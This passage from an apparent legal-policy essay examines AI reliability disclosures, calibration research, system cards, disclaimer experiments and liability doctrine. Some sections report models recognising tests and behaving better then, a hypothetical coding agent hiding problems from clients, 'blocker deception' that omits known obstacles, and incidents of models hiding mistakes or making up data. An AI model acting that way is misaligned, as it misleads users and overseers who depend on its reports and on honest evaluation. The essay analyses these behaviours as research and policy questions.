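Early evidence about self-knowledge was more encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They measured this from the probabilities a model assigned to the answers, not from a confidence level it stated. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The models did this fairly well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on kinds of question not included in the training.

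Companies now train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, which can disturb this calibration. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then and finds that overconfidence is common and the evidence on self-assessment is mixed. In several studies, models largely failed to express their internal uncertainty in words. Researchers improved this by rewarding models during training for judging their own accuracy well. Telling a model in its instructions that it was good at assessing itself also helped.

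These improvements are in how well a model's words match its internal uncertainty, which the researchers call faithful calibration. This is closer to sincerity than to accuracy. A model with an internal confidence of 95 per cent in a wrong dose would be perfectly faithful if it expressed 95 per cent confidence. Faithful wording would help a patient only if the model's internal uncertainty were a good guide to how often such answers are right.

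Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer several kinds of question about their own behaviour. One of their examples shows that even strong models can be poor at this. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a maths problem correctly, answering 623. After the researchers inserted a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When the researchers asked each model whether the insertion would change its answer, both said it would not.

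A simple accuracy score can hide such failures. A model whose answer changes in only 5 per cent of cases can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore gave credit only for doing better than a fixed guess. A regulator that tested self-reports would need a similar rule, or a company could pass by having its model claim its average success rate every time.

The researchers trained each model by recording how it behaved and then rewarding it for predicting that behaviour correctly. Three fairly small open models, from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, improved on average, including on question sets left out of the training. The gains were uneven, and training only on predictions about long conversations helped two of the models but made Alibaba's worse. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well on the largest commercial models, but the results suggest that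 poor self-reports stem partly from what developers choose to train for. If so, a company would find it harder to argue that a duty to improve them is impossible to meet.

The trained models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models did. In one comparison, Alibaba's model predicted the behaviour of Meta's model better than Meta's model did. A patient doesn't need to care whether a correct self-report comes from introspection. If a separate program can predict when a chatbot's drug advice will be wrong, the company could show users that prediction instead of the chatbot's own.

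Some models seem to have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns of activity that represented particular concepts, such as text in capital letters, into a model's processing, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Newer models have since replaced both, and the most capable models tested did best, so later models may do better. But noticing a planted concept is much simpler than noticing that one's advice about epilepsy drugs is wrong, and even for the simpler task, a 20 per cent success rate would be far too low for a legal duty to depend on.

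General progress may not close the gap by itself. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a wide range of tests, including some of whether they knew how to solve a problem. The best model slightly beat the human averages overall, but most models were well behind people at monitoring their own thinking and knowing the limits of their knowledge. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, are now well out of date. Li and colleagues also found that better reasoning didn't necessarily bring better self-awareness, which fits the results of Barkan and colleagues on long coding jobs.

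Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but that behaviour shifted during training, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Zeng and colleagues checked for a similar problem and found that updating their records during training made no significant difference, perhaps because the training changed the models only slightly. A careful developer would still have to test the retrained model before relying on its self-reports, and could then give users the test results directly.

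## Whether makers can know and state the limits in advance

Test results are usually a better guide to a model's limits than the model's own account of them. Testing also matters in American warning law, because a maker generally has to warn only of dangers it knew about or could have discovered by competent testing. But testers can produce several accurate scores for the same model, and a customer who sees only one may badly misjudge how far to trust the model.

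### One model, several accurate scores

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and had each model answer every question six times. From those answers they calculated how likely a model was to get a question right on a single try, and how likely it was to get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

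The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86 per cent.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers right | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| A single answer right | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| All 16 answers right | 92.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these rows. Someone who asks a chatbot one question should care most about the middle row. A business that runs the same job every night with nobody checking should care more about the bottom row, where the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra grows from about 7 points to 29.

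An error rate also depends on what is counted. According to figures that the news site Aigazine relays from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8 per cent of its claims wrong, but 5.8 per cent of its answers contained at least one major error. Both figures can be true because an answer usually contains several claims. With seven independent claims, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5 per cent. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, but a company could still choose the smaller figure for its advertisements.

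Test conditions also affect a score. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. A buyer can't interpret such a score without knowing how the testers got it, which is why Texas made Pieces explain any metric it advertises.

### Knowing the kind of task but not the question

Kelly and colleagues found that visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions in a picture, accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the strict test on 97.5 per cent of the groups about mathematics and symbols but only 69.9 per cent of those about vision. A developer with these results could write a specific warning about pictures.

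Users would have trouble working out these limits. The people who tried the questions did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for the models. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that the limits were obvious.

Predicting which question a model will fail is much harder. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries and the other three versions in 11 of 324. Among the 12 best models, failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same group. A developer can state that its model is poor at a kind of task but can't list every question the model will get wrong. The Fifth Circuit's asbestos ruling set a similar limit on what a manufacturer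 must predict in a warning.

Some failures are also easier to find than others. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8 per cent chance of success on every try at every question, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual rate was 92 per cent, because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. A tester can find such a failure with one try, but a user can't expose it by asking again. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict test came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from questions that it failed only sometimes.

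These percentages shouldn't go on a label. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so models probably fail at easy tasks less often than the exam results suggest. Individual people also made mistakes, correctly answering about 91 per cent of the original questions from each group.

A developer might not escape liability by showing that few of its competitors test for consistency. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The exam needed only 3,264 answers from each model, a trivial number for a company the size of OpenAI. If such a test would have revealed a dangerous weakness,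 a plaintiff could reasonably argue that the weakness was knowable.

### From the laboratory to a deployer's product

Kelly and colleagues gave the models no extra instructions and no tools such as web search. Most deployers add both. A tax company might connect a model to its own library of guides. The product might do better than the laboratory score if the library were current, or much worse if half the guides were two years old.

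Deployers also choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning usually costs more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the strict test on 68 per cent of groups at its highest reasoning setting and 35 per cent at a low one. A deployer that saw only the first figure and bought the cheaper setting would get a much less reliable product than it expected.

An upgrade can make a product worse. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points above GPT-6 Astra. At the low setting, GPT-6 Astra scored about 81 per cent, only 2.5 points below its score at the highest setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra dropped at least 18 points, to roughly 73 per cent. The margins of error are several points wide, so it is uncertain which model did better at the low setting. But a deployer using that setting would have no reason to tell its customers that the new model was more reliable.

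Developers can reduce this problem by testing at the settings people use. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because those cover the vast majority of usage.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they would with a customer. Suppose a coding agent hides a problem from its client in 10 per cent of ordinary jobs but in only 2 per cent of jobs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of

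0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

The developer could publish that figure in good faith, and it would be less than half the rate that clients face.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges the problem. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

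A model's ability to recognise a test probably distorts measurements of its conduct more than measurements of its knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong tax threshold will give the wrong figure both in tests and in use, but whether it mentions a missing file can depend on whether it recognises a test. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and found about half as many serious warning signs in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't give the rate of such signs in a customer's own work.

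### Labels that go out of date

A deployer trying to keep its warnings current would have had five changes to consider in the eleven weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the card on 22 September, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to both on 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another update to Luna on 29 October, and GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November.

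A model's name doesn't always identify the version. When OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August, it kept the July version in two of its products, so a label about "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have been ambiguous. Published figures can also be wrong from the start. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the scores it had published 19 days earlier for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

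Disclosure is still possible, but each figure needs a model version and a date, and a web page suits it better than a fixed document. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI set up a page for ongoing reports of results such as hallucination rates, since system cards describe a model at launch.

Some failures are discovered only in use. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future. Deployers could use these reports to decide what to test next, although they can't tell from six cases how common the behaviour is.

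### What two system cards disclose

OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 report extensive testing, most of it for dangers other than ordinary wrong answers. The GPT-6 Astra card has nearly 30 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and about one page on hallucinations. That page covers how the model performed on cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but not how often an ordinary answer is wrong, and they leave out every error that no user noticed.

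OpenAI built its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra from difficult conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so customers may see fewer failures. The main score measures whether an answer complied with OpenAI's safety policies, so an incorrect answer about a tax deadline could pass if the policies permitted it.

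These choices suit a company that wants to find dangerous behaviour and compare one model with the next, but they are much less helpful to a patient deciding whether to check an answer about her tablets. The card's health chapter has one part on HealthBench and another on simulated conversations about mental health, and neither title names a task such as checking two drugs for interactions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) comes closer to a targeted warning. It has a section on "blocker deception" and lists the new models' omission of known obstacles among its main findings. An office manager could act on this by checking that an agent had opened every file it was supposed to use.

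A reader would first have to find the warning in the technical document. OpenAI's launch page for the same models uses the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards", but a professional who left a known obstacle out of a report would usually fall below those standards. Under a duty not to mislead, a court could ask whether such a warning corrects the impression that the heading creates.

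### Letting published tests count in court

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft from 2026, argues that ordinary people can't foresee how AI systems will fail because they expect them to reason like people. The companies that could find out have little incentive to do so. Courts should therefore presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A company could rebut these presumptions with four kinds of evidence:

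- published analyses of the model's behaviour, including how it is likely to fail with ordinary users;
- tests by independent third parties on a representative sample of real uses;
- data and code that allow others to verify the results, shared privately where trade secrets require it;
- a review before anyone puts the model to a new use.

At present, a developer's own tests can be the best evidence against it, because they prove that it knew of a weakness. Under Rane's proposal, a developer without tests would be worse off. If its chatbot missed a dangerous drug combination, the court would start with a presumption against the developer, and it would have nothing to rebut that presumption.

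OpenAI's cards report tests of how its models could go wrong, contrary to Rane's claim that the leading developers reveal none. The GPT-6 Astra card also includes outside evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which cover misaligned behaviour and how well people can monitor the model. But for someone with a drug or tax question, independent tests on a representative sample of such questions would be much more useful.

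The proposal could protect companies too much if publishing any test were enough. A developer might publish its chatbot's poor results on drug interactions, leave the problem alone and then claim that the harm was foreseeable to everyone. To prevent this, courts could accept test results only as evidence about the tasks tested, and still ask whether the developer could have fixed the weakness at reasonable cost. The presumption against risky uses could also keep a helpful medical chatbot away from people with no doctor until someone had paid for the tests.

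Kierans and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, offer aviation as an example to follow. Companies that write aircraft software must document it throughout its life so that regulators can audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The comparison is weaker for products that change as often as ChatGPT, because an outside tester might finish a report just as the developer replaces the model.

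### Three notices for a tax assistant

A hypothetical tax-software company builds an assistant for American taxpayers on a large developer's model. This use is plausible because OpenAI demonstrated GPT-6 Astra by having it fill in a Form 1040, the main American income tax return. The company has accountants grade 2,000 answers that the assistant gave to real customers, which takes about 167 hours at five minutes per answer. The figures in this example are invented.

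| Task | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a form or a term | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Common deductions and credits | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Reading amounts from photographed documents | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Income earned in two states | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All | 2,000 | 86 | 4.3% |

Warning law rarely covers purely financial loss, but the factors from the boat case (whether a warning gets attention, names the specific risks and is forceful enough) are still a sensible way to judge what the company tells its customers.

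The company could begin with a footer: "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important answers before you file." This footer has the same faults as ChatGPT's on all three factors. It gives the same mild warning for a question about two states, where the assistant is wrong a quarter of the time, as for a question about the meaning of "dependant".

The company could also publish the table, which would identify the specific risks and be useful to an accountant or a journalist. But a customer who moved from Ohio to Oregon in June would have to find the table, realise that the fourth row described her, and apply it to the answer on her screen. Even then, she would not learn from it what a mistake might cost. The table alone would probably be inadequate for most customers.

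A third option is a notice that appears when a customer's question involves income from two states:

> You earned income in two states this year. In our tests, this assistant got about one in four questions like this wrong, usually by assigning income to the wrong state. You could overpay one state and owe the other a penalty. We recommend asking an accountant before you file.

This does best on all three factors. It appears beside the answer it concerns, describes the mistake and its consequences, and is more forceful than the footer. The wording "about one in four" is fair for a sample of 100, since the true error rate could plausibly be from 18 to 34 per cent.

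The notice depends on software that recognises two-state questions. Suppose the software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The notice would then appear under 128 of the 2,000 answers, of which about 24 would be wrong. The other 62 wrong answers would carry no notice, because most of the assistant's mistakes come from tasks that it usually does well. The company should therefore keep the footer, so that customers don't assume that an answer without a notice is right.

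The maker could deal with many of the remaining errors by changing the design. Photographs caused 32 mistakes, more than the two-state questions did. If the assistant showed each photograph beside the amount it had read, the customer could compare them in a few seconds.

The company would have to recheck the figures whenever the developer changed the model. If it tried 100 new two-state questions and the assistant got 15 wrong, the improvement could be luck. The company would learn more by asking both versions the same few hundred questions.

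### What each company knows

The tax company could not have written its notice from the developer's documents alone. Only the company can measure how its instructions and guides affect the answers, which questions its customers ask, and how often they photograph a form badly. It also knows whether an accountant reviews a return before it is filed, and it can best find out what a mistake costs the customer.

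The developer holds other facts that the tax company needs. It knows how the model performed in the developer's tests at each reasoning setting, which weaknesses remain from earlier versions, and whether the model showed signs of recognising when it was being tested. It receives complaints from users of many different products. It also knows when it will replace a version and what it has changed. If it makes a change without telling the tax company, an accurate notice can become false, and the tax company may have no reason to suspect it.

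A sensible law would divide the duty in the same way. The developer would disclose the kinds of task its model does badly, with the version, date and setting for each result, and would announce changes in advance. The deployer would test its finished product on its customers' questions and warn them about what it found. A shop with three employees can't pay for 167 hours of marking, so it would rely heavily on the developer's disclosures, but it could at least pass on the ones relevant to its customers.

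ChatGPT has no such division, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the product. With users' consent, OpenAI could collect real questions about epilepsy drugs, have doctors mark a sample of the answers, and show the error rate to users who later ask about these drugs.

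## Whether people act on warnings

A notice that an AI model often gets tax questions involving two states wrong protects a customer only if she sees it, believes it and changes what she does. In a review of the research, Blanchard and colleagues separate three things a warning might affect. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

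A warning can make people more sceptical of a chatbot without making them safer. One patient may doubt its mistaken advice about her tablets but follow it anyway because the pharmacy is closed. Another may check the advice on a website that repeats the mistake. A company therefore cannot tell whether its warning protected users just by surveying how sceptical they are.

All 18 studies in the review's table measure reliance, the last step in people's response to a warning, but only six measure verification and two measure scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people missed it, dismissed it, or tried to check the answer and couldn't. If they missed it, the warning needs a better position on the screen, but if they saw it and couldn't act on it, it needs different wording.

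Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings about errors are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but the particular falsehoods AI had generated influenced them as much as before. The reviewers think it is more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, though they found little evidence on this, and field studies of real products are rare.

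### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the same warning that Scott Winters had on his screen. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases and asked them to choose between two diagnoses that both fitted the symptoms. Each student then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent copy of the warning.

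The students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it. The difference was small, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, which is consistent with the warning having anywhere from halved the rate of changes, to about 8 per cent, to doubled it, to about 32 per cent.

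The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people had given advice in earlier research, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because both diagnoses fitted every case, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helps people catch a mistake. The warning may have made students think, though. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 per cent of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of those who weren't warned, a difference just short of statistical significance.

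A generic disclaimer did better in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 people in the United States to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimate the number of objects in pictures. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the LSAT advice wrong half the time. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw its least certain words highlighted in red, and a third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

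| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers seem to have made people follow less advice of both kinds. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, which is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that it prompted people to think again. People can often solve an LSAT question by thinking, but a patient can't work out that way whether two drugs interact.

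The result is also fragile. It was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of many comparisons. The groups' final test scores did not differ significantly, and no intervention reliably improved people's use of advice in the estimation task. Each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect once users get used to it.

The strongest result in favour of disclaimers predates ChatGPT. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people each ask simulated voice assistants four questions about medicines. All the advice was potentially harmful in the circumstances. Half of the answers came with a disclaimer that the information was no alternative to a doctor's advice. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the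 64 cases with the disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without it.

That is a large effect, though participants only said what they would do, and the disclaimer was spoken aloud, so they could hardly overlook it. They still intended to follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases, and Bickmore and colleagues do not report that the disclaimer reduced that number. In interviews afterwards, one participant called the disclaimer a way for the company to cover itself. Another liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer".

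If many people reacted in that second way, disclaimers would make bad advice more credible. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that this sometimes happens, but the evidence is weak. It consists of comments from some of 52 survey respondents, most of them highly educated. Respondents also rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Since respondents reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer to see, they were probably not answering the question the researcher meant to ask.

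*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a larger survey that is hard to interpret for a different reason. In it, 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, saw 15 chatbot replies about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89 per cent for replies with a disclaimer and from about 41 to 88 per cent for those without. But six of the seven disclaimers were attached to accurate advice, while four of the five inaccurate replies had none, so comparing the two sets largely means comparing good advice with bad.

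The survey is more informative about whether people recognise bad advice without help. Respondents often did, but 36 per cent accepted a reply that explained a headache with disturbed vision as "probably just eye strain or dehydration". A warning to check doubtful answers won't help people who don't notice anything wrong with them.

### Doubt in the answer itself

A model can also express doubt in the answer, where a reader is less likely to skip it. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". It also cautions that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

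The guidance draws on an experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. They could use any resources. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal ("It's unclear, but") for the other.

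| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, some with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, some with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person kind of doubt, out of the two kinds tested, significantly improved people's accuracy. The researchers had added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It seems to have helped by prompting people to search the web, which the first-person group did for about 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others. Doubt should help more if a model expresses it mainly when it is wrong.

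The people without AI did at least as well as any other group. On questions the AI got wrong, they answered correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people who saw the AI's answer with no expression of doubt. Current products are probably wrong much less than half the time on questions like these, so the experiment exaggerates how much consulting one harms accuracy overall. But it does show that a plausible wrong answer can make people much less likely to choose the right one.

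First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no such doubt. If only one company adopted this wording, it might lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounded surer, which is a reason to require it of every company. The researchers nevertheless advised regulators not to impose blanket rules on expressing uncertainty until more research had been done.

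People respond strongly to how a model words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trivia experiment in which people could use a model's answer or look the question up themselves. They relied on the model 4 per cent of the time when its answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". People may not notice subtler hedges. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated how confident each chatbot reply sounded on a seven-point scale, and the average works out at 4.9 for replies written to sound confident and 5.0 for those written to sound tentative.

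Readers can also get a false impression from an answer that contains no statement about its reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. Internal confidence was calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, while readers saw only the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now replaced, to questions that the models got right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

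People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models begin each explanation with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. When those words matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

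A duty of calibration would therefore have to cover the length of explanations as well as words like "probably" and "definitely". A developer could choose those words carefully and still mislead users by having the model explain everything at length. A regulator that asked ordinary users how sure a chatbot sounds would need to show them whole answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did, not just isolated phrases.

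Links to sources may help more than explanations. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The reviewers suggest that a citation makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

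### Telling people where the system fails

The main test of targeted warnings is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The researchers asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite pictures or identify birds. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answer for each item, and a third also saw notes on the kinds of item the AI handled badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers staged the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items and on only 3 of the 10 items with notes.

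The results were more modest than Blanchard and colleagues' claim that these descriptions improved people's checking of errors and their reliance on the AI across all three tasks. People given the descriptions beat people working alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and about 8 on the birds, with no significant difference on the satellite pictures. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

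The clearest evidence that a note can prevent mistakes came from two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they trusted the AI over their own judgment. People who also saw the note did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. On the reviews, which people were poor at judging themselves, the notes brought no significant improvement on the items they covered. Yet the AI was right about one type of review only one time in five, so people could have been right four times in five by reversing its verdict.

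A warning that gives only an error rate may leave people unsure what to do. A warning about an AI system's tax advice could avoid this by recommending an accountant. In a warning about drug interactions, the pharmacist's telephone number may be the part that is useful to a patient.

Two other findings favour targeted warnings. In the review and bird tasks, participants with notes became more accurate as they worked through the 30 items, so at least over 15 minutes they were learning to use the notes rather than ignore them. The notes also made no significant difference to how helpful or trustworthy people found the AI. If that held for chatbots, companies would have less to fear from disclosing their products' weaknesses than the gas grill example suggests.

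Defenders of disclosure can reasonably argue that most of the evidence against warnings concerns generic notices, which Italy's competition authority accepted but which would probably fail the Fifth Circuit's test. Of the 18 studies in the review, only the one by Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of where a system fails, and it used staged answers to classification tasks with nothing at stake. None of the 18 compared how closely people check answers on risky and safe subjects. The failure of a generic footer is therefore weak evidence of how a customer would respond to a specific notice under her own question.

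This reply shows only that targeted warnings might work. Companies could test whether they do at little cost. The tax company could show its usual footer to all customers with income in two states, add the targeted notice for half of them, and then ask both groups whether they had consulted an accountant. If 10 per cent did so with the footer alone and 20 per cent with the notice, a test with about 200 customers in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The company should also count unnecessary visits to accountants, since three in four of the flagged answers would have been right. It should repeat the test a few months later to see whether customers had stopped paying attention to the notice.

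Such a trial would need to measure people using the product, because a model's score alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. When tested alone, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since replaced) identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. If a developer published the 94.9 per cent figure, it would be accurate, but most patients would badly misunderstand it.

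### What this means for the heeding presumption

The heeding presumption is too optimistic as a description of how people treat generic disclaimers. In an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, about 30 per cent of people intended to contact a professional after hearing a disclaimer, compared with 6 per cent without it. So of every 94 people who would not otherwise have intended to do so, the disclaimer would have persuaded about 24, or one in four. A plaintiff normally has to show that a warning would more probably than not have changed what she did, and a one-in-four chance is well below that standard.

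It doesn't follow that courts should drop the presumption that users would have heeded a warning. Suppose that 100 users each suffer a $10,000 injury from bad advice, and that a proper warning would have prevented 25 of the injuries. The missing warning caused $250,000 of harm. If every plaintiff must prove that she was probably one of the 25, and none has any evidence beyond these figures, the developer pays nothing. If the court presumes that all 100 would have listened, the developer pays $1 million. Geistfeld defended the presumption to keep developers from escaping liability entirely. A court could instead make the developer pay $250,000 by awarding each user a quarter of her loss, much as some American courts award partial damages when a doctor's negligence deprives a patient of a chance of recovery.

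The presumption also concerns an adequate warning, and nobody yet knows how many people would follow one. A user who ignored the footer, as Winters did, might still have followed a stronger notice, because people in the experiments who saw an answer expressing doubt in the first person behaved differently from people who saw the same answer without it.

A developer that used its own data to rebut the presumption that users heed warnings would be taking a risk. Proof that nine in ten users ignore its notices about drug interactions would also show that a notice was a poor way to deal with the danger. Under comment l of the Third Restatement, an injured user could then argue that the developer should have built in a database of interactions instead.

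### Doctors

The learned-intermediary rule protects patients only if doctors can catch a product's errors once warned. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, researchers gave six fictitious cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT, but for one group, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted it, and the group with the inserted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

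The doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course, which taught them more than a developer's warning could, and they still didn't reliably filter out the errors. The trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may have helped somewhat. But knowing in general that AI makes mistakes was not enough, which supports the reasoning in *Webb* about Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos.

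Beginners may fare worse. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve on having none. A teaching hospital that gave such a tool to its newest staff could lose more from the tool's errors than it gained from correct advice.

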